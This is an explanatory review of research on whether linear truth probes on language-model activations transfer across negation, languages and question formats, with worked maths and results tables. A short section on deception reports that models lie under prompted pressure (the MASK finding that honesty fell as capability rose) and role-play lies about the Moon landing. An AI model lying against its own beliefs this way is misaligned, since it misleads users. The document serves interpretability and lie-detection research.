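# Do truthfulness probes carry over to other languages, question formats and conversations?

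## What is a truth probe, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the text the model is processing is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's output does not always reflect the information inside it. For example, a chatbot can give a wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly in another context. Researchers trained most early probes on short English statements of fact that are easy to check, such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe's success on such statements does not show that it will work in other languages, on questions and answers, in long conversations or on text the model wrote itself. This matters because people most want to use probes where there are no labels to train them on.

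### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. First, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "New Orleans is in" the vector for "in" picks up information from the words before it. Then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to give every possible next token a probability ("Louisiana" should get a high one). A chatbot writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

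An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 activations. A probe usually takes one of them as input, and its results depend on which one.

Probes for statements usually read activations at the last token, because information only flows forward and no earlier token can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this directly in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran a model on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", swapped in activations one at a time from the same sentence with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each swap pushed the model towards answering TRUE. One influential group of activations was over the last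 word and the full stop. For LLaMA-2-13B, they then read activations from layer 15 at the full stop.

In longer answers, the last token may not be the best place to probe. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes to detect errors in trivia answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. A probe on the last generated token had an AUROC of 0.71 (defined below; 0.5 is chance). A probe on the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", scored 0.85.

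### Training a linear probe

Training a truth probe starts with statements labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with one correct and one incorrect country for each of several hundred large cities, which gave sentences like "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). Poulis and colleagues used 1,594 statements of this kind, 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. The researcher runs each statement through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and saves one activation vector. The researcher then trains the probe using only these vectors and their labels.

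A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Write h for the activation, μ for the average activation over the training set and w for the weights. The version in Poulis and colleagues is then

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression picks the w that minimises the average, over the training statements, of

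−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The penalty is small when the probe gives the right label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The resulting w is the truth direction. Moving an activation along w raises the predicted probability of truth, and moving it at right angles to w changes nothing.

Marks and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in this method. Suppose the activations also vary along some other feature, and that feature's direction is not at right angles to the direction of truth. Logistic regression then tilts w to avoid the interference. The tilted probe separates the training data well, but w no longer points along the truth. Their alternative, the difference-of-means or "mass-mean" probe, needs no optimisation:

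θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(true) = σ(θ · x).

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁻ is the mean of the false ones, and x is the activation after subtracting the dataset's average. They add a correction for test data from the same distribution as the training data, giving p(true) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the two classes. They leave the correction out when testing on a different dataset. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the corrected probe has the same direction as logistic regression.

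In larger models, difference-of-means and logistic regression probes classify about equally well, but their directions can differ in how much they change the model's output when added to its activations. Marks and Tegmark took directions learned from the city statements and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it judged false Spanish–English translations. On a scale where 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13. In LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55).

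A third method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wrote out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They subtracted each version's average activation so that the probe could not simply detect which word was present. Then they fitted a linear probe to minimise [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², where p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities for the two versions. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this gave 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Swapping "true" and "false" leaves the penalty unchanged, so the method finds an axis but does not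 identify which end is "true". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most salient feature left after the subtraction may be something other than knowledge, so the axis may not represent truth at all.

A control experiment in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes it unlikely that probes find a "truth direction" merely because they have thousands of dimensions to work with. On held-out statements about animals, four types of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 when Llama-3.1-8B had random weights, and 1.0 when it had its trained weights. So the direction comes from what the model learned, though it could still represent something that only accompanies truth in the training statements.

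### Statement truth, answer correctness and deception

A probe learns whatever distinction its labels mark, whether or not that distinction is truth, so the same formulas can serve different purposes. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) subtracts the mean activation of a model's failed attempts at problems from that of its successful ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) computes the same difference in means between deceptive and honest text. Studies often use "truthfulness" for three different targets that need to be separated.

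Statement truth is whether a sentence is true, regardless of who wrote it. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false whether a user or the model typed it. Marks and Tegmark studied only this kind of truth and explicitly excluded cases like "What country is Paris in? France", which they consider to have no truth value.

Answer correctness is whether an answer the model generated is right. Orgad and colleagues asked a model questions such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it answer freely and compared each answer with a reference answer, in this case "Hartford". The labels are specific to that model, since another model would get different questions wrong. Probes for answer correctness are often called hallucination detectors.

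A model deceives when it asserts something that contradicts what it says, or shows it knows, in a neutral context. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. Under the standard assistant prompt, the model in their example replied that the landing was real. When told to be a staunch conspiracy theorist, it replied that the government had faked it. They count the second reply as a lie because it contradicts the assistant's default answer. They concede that such role-play is not a clear example of deception, but defend the label because users see the same falsehood either way. By contrast, in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) require an intent to make the listener believe the statement, and they left obvious role-play out of their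 data.

The MASK benchmark also separates correctness from honesty. It infers a model's belief from its answers to neutral questions, then compares that belief with what the model says when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. A model that repeats a mistaken belief under this pressure is wrong but honest, while one that contradicts the belief has lied, even if its statement happens to be true. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). A probe trained to detect wrong answers may therefore miss lies and still be working as it should, because its training labels didn't mark lies.

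### Scoring a probe in a new setting

Transfer is how well a probe trained in one setting performs in another without retraining. A setting is a combination of language, text format, conversational context and authorship. The simplest cases change only the topic or the sentence pattern. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes, trained on plain and negated statements about cities, reached accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 on negated statements about Spanish words in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. On the same statements, it reports an accuracy of 0.50 for a classifier given only the wording.

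Accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which the probe's verdict is "true". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting one half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a useless one gives 0.5. For example, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) scores 500 correct and 1,499 incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. That makes 749,500 possible pairs, and an AUROC of 0.693 means that the correct answer came out ahead in 69.3% of them. (The paper also gives 69.3% as the share of questions on which the correct answer beat all three of its rivals. That is a different quantity, with a chance level of 25%, and the two would match only by coincidence.)

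An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a probe at 0.1 separates the classes as well as a probe at 0.9. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) stresses that an AUROC far below chance is therefore no evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth, since a probe couldn't be wrong so reliably without truth-related information.

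### Three ways to fail, in two dimensions

A two-dimensional example can show what goes wrong when a probe is transferred, although real activations have thousands of dimensions. In the example's training setting, every true statement sits at (1, 0) and every false one at (−1, 0). The difference of means points along the first axis, so the probe's score is the first coordinate and the threshold is 0. We then apply the unchanged probe to new settings, each with equal numbers of true and false statements. Centring means subtracting the new setting's average activation before applying the probe.

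| New setting | True at | False at | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Shifted by (3, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| Turned by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Reversed | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0% | 0 | 0% |

After the shift, true statements score 4 and false ones 2. Both scores are above the threshold, so the probe labels everything true and is right half the time, but every true statement still scores higher than every false one. Centring, which subtracts the average (3, 0), puts the points back where they were in training. After the turn, all statements score 0 and the probe cannot separate them, although a new probe trained in that setting would separate them perfectly along the second axis. After the reversal, the probe labels every statement wrongly. Centring changes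 nothing after the turn or the reversal, because the average is already (0, 0).

A similar shift appears in real data, though in probes for compliance rather than truth. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares 20 domains and finds that AUROC drops only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. Average accuracy at a fixed threshold also drops only slightly, from 0.903 to 0.880, but it falls to 0.556 in the worst cases. Anyone who looked only at accuracy in those cases would wrongly blame the direction instead of the threshold.

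Centring needs a sample of text from the new setting. The sample needs no labels, but its mix of true and false statements matters. If 90% of the shifted statements are true, their average is (3.8, 0). Centring then leaves the true statements at 0.2, barely above the threshold, and the false ones at −1.8. With any realistic scatter, the probe would classify many true statements as false. Centring moves every score in a setting by the same amount, so it cannot change the AUROC within one setting, though it can when a test pools several settings with different averages.

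A reversal is a turn of 180 degrees, so one formula covers both turning and reversing. If each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the new setting is turned by an angle α, the gap between a random true score and a random false one has mean 2 cos α and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(√2 cos α), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0.92 with no turn, 0.76 at 60 degrees, 0.5 at 90 and 0.08 at 180. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar regularity in Llama-3.3-70B. The cosine of the angle between pairs of probe directions, weighted by how much the test activations vary along each dimension, accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC. The ordinary cosine accounted for only 56%, because most of the model's 8,192 dimensions barely vary and add noise. Probes whose directions have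 an ordinary cosine near zero may therefore still transfer.

Both kinds of failure can occur in a single model. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, plain and negated city statements separate true from false in opposite directions. Some layers later the two directions are at right angles, and later still they line up. Marks and Tegmark had already centred each dataset, so centring does not remove this misalignment. They suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated in both "The city of Beijing is in China", which is true, and "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false. Poulis and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

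### Uniformity

Transfer also bears on the philosophical question of whether a language model has anything that should be called belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. One of them, uniformity, concerns transfer. It requires that the representation of truth be the same across domains and that the same decoding scheme work in all of them. A representation that works for the relative sizes of numbers but fails for the locations of cities is not uniform. The other three requirements are accuracy (the decoded beliefs are mostly right where the model should know the facts), coherence (they stay consistent under negation, rephrasing and logical combination) and use (the model uses the representation to produce its output).

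Uniformity can range from one direction at one layer that represents truth for every sentence to no direction that holds steady even within a narrow topic. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall in between. If a model stores truth along the same dimension everywhere but flips the direction with the subject matter, they count that as a different decoding scheme. The reversed setting in the table therefore fails the requirement, even though flipping the scores would give a perfect ranking. The shifted setting is harder to classify, because it is unclear from their definition whether a scheme that first subtracts each domain's average is still one scheme. They allow more elaborate methods than a single fixed direction, provided that one method works across a wide range of domains. They call the requirement pragmatic because someone who cannot tell in advance where to look for the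 truth of a new sentence gets little help from knowing that the model encodes it somewhere.

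## Does a truth direction found in English hold for statements in other languages?

Doubts about transfer began within English. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and it was highly accurate. Their training statements were all affirmative, like "The moon orbits around the Earth". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) report in *Truth is Universal* that Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the network failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned something that accompanies truth only in affirmative statements. If adding one word can make the network fail, changing the language, which replaces nearly every word, could do at least as much damage.

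### One direction for truth and one that flips with negation

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure with two directions instead of one. They took six sets of affirmative statements, on topics such as cities, chemical symbols and animals ("The giant anteater is a fish"), and inserted "not" into each statement to make six more sets. They ran LLaMA3-8B on all of them, saved the activation at layer 12 over the final full stop, and approximated each activation as

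a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation of the set the statement belongs to, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G, the general truth direction, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The vector t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

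The product τp is +1 exactly when the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. "The city of Bhopal is in India" and "The city of Bhopal is not in India" therefore lie on the same side along t_P but on opposite sides along t_G. This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that some layers represent whether two names belong together, regardless of what the sentence asserts about them.

The formula also predicts when a probe trained only on affirmative statements will fail. True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe points along t_G + t_P. True and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements is then proportional to

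(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe still works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P. If the two vectors are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones.

All three cases seem to occur at different depths of one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation in the activations that each direction explains. At layer 7, where probes trained on affirmative statements rank negated ones backwards, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.09. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues chose for LLaMA3-8B, each explained about 0.33. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and t_P's share was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a general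 property of truth directions. A test in another language could therefore succeed or fail depending on the layer.

Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions, t_G and t_P, by ordinary least squares, using the same number of statements from each set. When true and false statements are equally common, the solution depends on two vectors, one for affirmative statements and one for negated ones. Each vector is half the difference between the mean true and mean false activations. t_G is the average of the two vectors, and t_P is half their difference. On a topic left out of training, t_G classified both kinds of statement well, while t_P classified affirmative statements correctly but misclassified nearly all negated ones.

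Their full classifier has four steps:

1. Estimate t_G from affirmative and negated statements.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements, which gives a polarity direction. (This direction only detects negation. It is not t_P.)
3. Project each activation onto both directions, and multiply the projection onto t_G by the square root of the number of tokens, because that projection shrinks as statements get longer.
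4. Fit a second logistic regression to the resulting pairs of numbers, so that the threshold for "true" can differ between affirmative and negated statements.

On unseen topics, this classifier reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for plain logistic regression trained on the same mixture of statements and 82.3% for contrast-consistent search. Adding negated statements to the training data therefore explains the accuracy on new topics, and the classifier's extra steps didn't improve it. Those steps helped somewhat on sentences joined by "and" or "or", where the classifier scored 75.1% and logistic regression 70.2%, and they helped more on lies the model told in role-play.

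Negated statements also help test whether a probe merely detects likely text. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. The true statements therefore tend to be less likely than the false ones, but truth probes often transferred to these negated statements anyway.

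After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth only within that topic. A probe trained on a narrow topic in one language can also pick up these features.

### Could a change of language act like a negation?

A reader of the authors' Alignment Forum summary of *Truth is Universal* raised this possibility, asking whether t_G is a basic feature of the model or a mixture of several, and warning that a mixture could fail on French text. The algebra is the same as for negation. Suppose that activations also contain a term τℓ t_L, where ℓ is +1 in English and −1 in French. Training only on English statements, both affirmative and negated, would then give the direction t_G + t_L, and more English data could not separate the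 two terms. In French, true and false statements would differ along t_G − t_L, so the probe would work only if t_G were longer than t_L.

The reply conceded that the experiments could not rule this out. It listed changes under which t_G had still worked, including new topics, new sentence types, role-play and other punctuation marks, and agreed that many more such tests were needed.

Bürger and colleagues also tested German. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a brief demonstration that probes trained on English show "certain generalization" to German statements. This is evidence against a large t_L between the two languages, but German is about the easiest case, because it is closely related to English, uses the same alphabet and is plentiful in training data. In statements about places, many of the names hardly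 change: "The city of Paris is in France" becomes "Die Stadt Paris liegt in Frankreich". A probe could pass this test partly by recognising the same pairs of names.

### Separate probes in sixteen languages

A truth direction can transfer to another language only if the model's activations separate true from false statements in that language. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence on whether they do in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*. They used Google Translate to translate Marks and Tegmark's 1,496 city statements into 15 other languages, put a translated instruction to judge the statement before each one, and trained a separate linear probe for each language on 80% of the statements. They tested each probe on the remaining 20% in the same language, so the accuracies below do not measure transfer.

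| Language | Family | Gemma-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| German | Germanic | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| French | Romance | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | Romance | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Russian | Slavic | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Oriya | Indo-Aryan | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Burmese | Sino-Tibetan | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Indonesian | Austronesian | 0.99 | 0.97 |
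| Hawaiian | Austronesian | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Kannada | Dravidian | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Tamil | Dravidian | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Telugu | Dravidian | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Kazakh | Turkic | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Turkmen | Turkic | 0.76 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to resource level, meaning how much digital text exists in a language. They class the Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages in the table, along with Chinese and Indonesian, as high-resource and the rest as low-resource. Script also seems to matter. Indonesian is unrelated to English but uses the same alphabet, and it scores as high as German, while Chinese scores lower than both despite its abundant text. The model matters too. In Burmese, Gemma-7B reached 0.81 and Qwen-7B only 0.44.

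Some of the lowest scores are too low to be due to chance. With about 300 test statements, random guessing would almost always score between 0.44 and 0.56, yet Qwen-7B's Tamil probe scored 0.39 and the much smaller Qwen-0.5B's Burmese probe scored 0.33. A likely cause is that the dataset pairs each city once with the right country and once with a wrong one. If a random split puts one statement in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorised the city's training label will get the test statement wrong. These scores suggest that the probes learned to recognise cities but learned little about truth, at least with so few examples. All the statements were also affirmative, so even the probes that scored 0.99 may point along t_G + t_P rather than t_G.

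Li and colleagues also compared the probes' directions. In Qwen-1.8B, the German and French directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the English one across most layers, while the similarity for languages such as Tamil, Telugu and Oriya was typically below 0.3. These numbers come from sentiment probes trained on 800 hotel opinions, but the paper reports the same pattern for the city statements. A low cosine is weak evidence of a different truth direction here, because a probe that hardly works has a direction that is mostly noise. It also doesn't settle whether the probes transfer, since Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine predicts transfer poorly.

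### Transfer between languages on questions with false premises

Xiao and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between many pairs of languages, but they used questions instead of statements. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, because OpenAI released it. The question is neither true nor false, and it presupposes that Google released ChatGPT instead of asserting it, as a false statement would. A probe for false premises might detect that the premise is false, but it might also detect that the question has no straightforward answer, or that "Google" and "ChatGPT" make an unusual pair. The researchers were studying what they call the knowledge boundary, the line between questions a model can and cannot answer, and their results bear on statement truth only indirectly.

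Annotators built the questions by flipping the premise of each one in an existing English set, for example by replacing "Google" with "OpenAI". GPT-4o translated the results into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the translations. Xiao and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the last token of the question for every layer and language, and tested each probe unchanged on the other languages. The table averages their results for seven of the languages in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, at layer 3, where transfer was worst, and layer 19, where it was best.

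| Probe trained on | Layer 3, same language | Layer 3, other six | Layer 19, same language | Layer 19, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Thai | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Khmer | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Indonesian | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Malay | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

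Averaged over all pairs of different languages, accuracy rose from 0.57 at layer 3 to 0.81 at layer 19, while accuracy within a language was nearly the same at both layers (0.84 and 0.85). Someone choosing a layer by its English accuracy would have had little reason to prefer layer 19. Similarly, one can't predict how a probe will handle negation from its English accuracy on affirmative statements. Accuracy across languages also rose in Llama-3.1-8B, peaking in the middle layers, and it fell in the last layers in both model families. Xiao and colleagues connect this pattern to an earlier proposal that models first process the input in its own language, then work in a shared space dominated by languages such as English, and then return to the original language to write the answer.

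These accuracies probably overstate how well the probes work. At layer 3, the Chinese probe scored exactly 0.25 on four of the other languages, and the Khmer probe scored between 0.74 and 0.76 on every language, including Khmer. Probes that gave the same answer to every question would produce this pattern if about three quarters of the test questions belonged to one class. Always guessing that class would then score about 0.75. Compared with that baseline, the English probe at layer 19 makes fewer than half as many errors in English (0.89 accuracy), but only about a sixth fewer in Thai and Khmer (0.79 each). The baseline also weakens the paper's conclusion that low-resource languages such as Khmer transfer especially well to others, because a probe that always guessed the majority class would perform equally well in every language. AUROC would show whether the probes are doing more than this,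 but the paper uses accuracy as its main measure.

### Aligning the languages

Xiao and colleagues then tried to improve transfer without retraining the probe. The simpler of their two methods is mean shifting. It takes the average activation of a set of questions in the probe's language, subtracts the average for the same questions in the new language, and adds the difference to every new activation:

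x′ = x + (μ_source − μ_target).

This is another form of centring. The two averages come from translations of the same questions, so both have the same mix of true and false premises, which avoids the distortion an unequal mix would cause.

Mean shifting greatly improved transfer across the layers. Like any centring, it doesn't change how the probe ranks statements within a language, so all of its benefit must come from correcting the threshold. The probe's direction was therefore already usable, and much of the apparent failure between languages came from a shift that made the threshold wrong.

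A gap remained, and the second method nearly closed it. Linear projection looks for a matrix W that turns the activations of questions in the new language into those of their translations:

W = argmin ‖X_source − X_target W‖².

Each row of X_source and X_target holds the activation for one question. Unlike a shift, W can rotate and stretch the space, so it can correct for a direction that has rotated. There are fewer questions than dimensions, so many matrices fit the training questions equally well. Xiao and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse, which selects the matrix with the smallest norm. This matrix also worked on new questions, although it could easily have overfitted the training questions.

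That success shows that a linear map carries the information the probe uses from one language to another, but not that the original direction was the same in both. W also has a practical drawback, since each pair of languages needs its own matrix and a set of translated sentences to fit it, though the sentences don't need labels.

Some results with projection were better than those of probes trained in the test language itself. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best accuracy for Thai (88.3%) and Malay (88.6%) came from a probe trained on Chinese, and the best for Khmer (88.2%) from one trained on Malay. In the 7B model, probes trained on Khmer did better on other languages after projection than on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that projection removes detail irrelevant to the task. In support, they report that English activations needed 116 dimensions to account for 95% of their variance before projection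 onto Khmer and 87 afterwards. This explanation is plausible, but the 14B accuracies are the highest from many combinations of layer and training language, and picking the highest of many noisy results inflates the reported accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues translated Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements from English into Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian and Thai, and fitted a linear classifier to layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B on all eight languages at once. They report no transfer scores for these statements, but their figure shows a single axis separating true from false in every language and topic. This suggests that the languages share a truth direction. Because the classifier was trained on all of them, though, we don't know whether a probe trained only on English would find that direction. It might miss it, since Bürger and colleagues found t_G only by training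 on affirmative and negated statements together, and a probe trained on affirmative statements alone missed it.

### A comparison with grammaticality

Researchers have also tested whether probes for other properties of whole sentences, such as grammaticality, work across languages. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish 50,000 English sentences from copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They then tested the probes on linguists' collections of acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

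On similar collections of single sentences, the probe's AUROC in Gemma-2-9B was about 0.80 in English, 0.70 in Italian and Japanese, and 0.65 in Russian. On collections of matched pairs, it fell from 0.79 in English to 0.73 in Dutch and 0.67 in Chinese. The probe still did better than the model's own sentence probabilities, whose AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.59 in Italian, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.68 outside English.

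Probes trained on other languages did worse. In Llama-3.2-1B they scored between 0.49 and 0.60 when tested on a language they weren't trained on. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that English dominates the model's internal space. The comparison is uneven, though, because the English probe was trained on deliberately damaged sentences and the others on the linguists' collections. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used difference-of-means probes on 25 models and also found that grammaticality generalises across languages "to some degree".

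Grammaticality thus seems to transfer less well than false premises do, though the sizes of the drops are not comparable because one study reports AUROC and the other accuracy. This difference is expected, since a good translation keeps a statement's truth value, while the rules of grammar vary between languages. But the fact that grammaticality transfers at all suggests that some transfer between languages may be normal for any property of a sentence that a model represents. A truth probe might therefore transfer even if it detects a property that merely accompanies truth.

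### Languages tested for statement truth

Among these studies, only the German one directly tests whether a truth probe trained on English statements works unchanged on statements in another language. Xiao and colleagues' shared axis also covers Romance languages, Indonesian and Thai, all of which the models' developers claim to support. Li and colleagues' separate probes also cover the Slavic, Indo-Aryan, Sino-Tibetan, Dravidian and Turkic families, but they show only whether a model separates true from false within each language. The experiments in Vietnamese, Khmer, Malay and Lao used only questions, not statements.

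None of these studies tests whether a probe for statement truth transfers to a low-resource language. The truth experiments leave out Arabic, Hebrew, Swahili, Yoruba, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean, although the grammaticality probes cover Japanese. Material exists to fill some of these gaps. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They tested the answers of 12 open models rather than probing their activations, and found the models most truthful in English and least truthful in Basque. Basque would be a much harder test than German because it has no known relatives and is very different from English, and because the models are less proficient in it.

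## Can a detector of wrong answers trained in one language work in another?

A model can answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German, but gave wrong answers in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Translating a set of questions can therefore change which answers a detector should flag as wrong. This makes the detector's transfer between languages harder to interpret than that of a probe for statement truth, because a translated statement keeps its truth value.

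A detector trained on English answers might do badly on Urdu ones for two reasons. The model may represent correctness differently in Urdu, so the detector reads the wrong part of the activations. Alternatively, the model may know less in Urdu or understand the question less well, so it makes more mistakes and different ones. A higher error rate alone doesn't change the AUROC, but a change in the kinds of mistakes can. For instance, a detector that has learned to recognise guesses about obscure counties may miss a confident answer to a misread question.

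### Separating encoding from knowledge

It helps to train another detector on Urdu answers and compare the two. Write A(en→ur) for the AUROC of an English-trained detector on Urdu answers. The total drop then splits into two parts:

A(en→en) − A(en→ur) = [A(en→en) − A(ur→ur)] + [A(ur→ur) − A(en→ur)].

The first bracket is how much harder it is to detect mistakes in Urdu, even with Urdu training data. The second is how much worse a detector does on Urdu when it is trained in another language instead of Urdu. This second comparison tests both detectors on the same Urdu answers, so the model's knowledge is the same for both.

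Datta and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate about 2,500 questions each on capitals, countries and official languages, and tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on them. Their detector is a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which reads the model's final layer at the first token of the answer. The table shows their results for the questions about capitals, averaged over the four models, with detectors that read the output of the attention step.

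| Language of answers | Model's accuracy | AUROC, trained on same language | AUROC, trained on English | AUROC, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

In Urdu, the total drop is 0.28, of which 0.10 comes from the harder task and 0.18 from training on English. Training on English also accounts for the larger part of the drop in German, Hindi and Bengali. The models answer only about a third as many questions correctly in Urdu as in English, yet an Urdu-trained detector still finds a useful signal, which the English-trained detector almost entirely misses. This suggests that the models encode correctness differently in the two languages, but doesn't prove it, because the English-trained detector learned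 only from mistakes the models make in English.

Training on all five languages closes most of the gap, but the training data then include labelled answers in the test language, so this doesn't show transfer without retraining. The result could reflect either a signal that all five languages share or separate signals that the network learned at the same time.

When detectors trained in English are tested in other languages, their AUROCs are mostly a little above 0.5, and the lowest for capitals is 0.41 (Mistral-7B in Urdu). These values look more like the result of a direction that has turned by about 90 degrees than of a reversal, which would give an AUROC near 0. Datta and colleagues use an invented example of a reversal to illustrate the failure.

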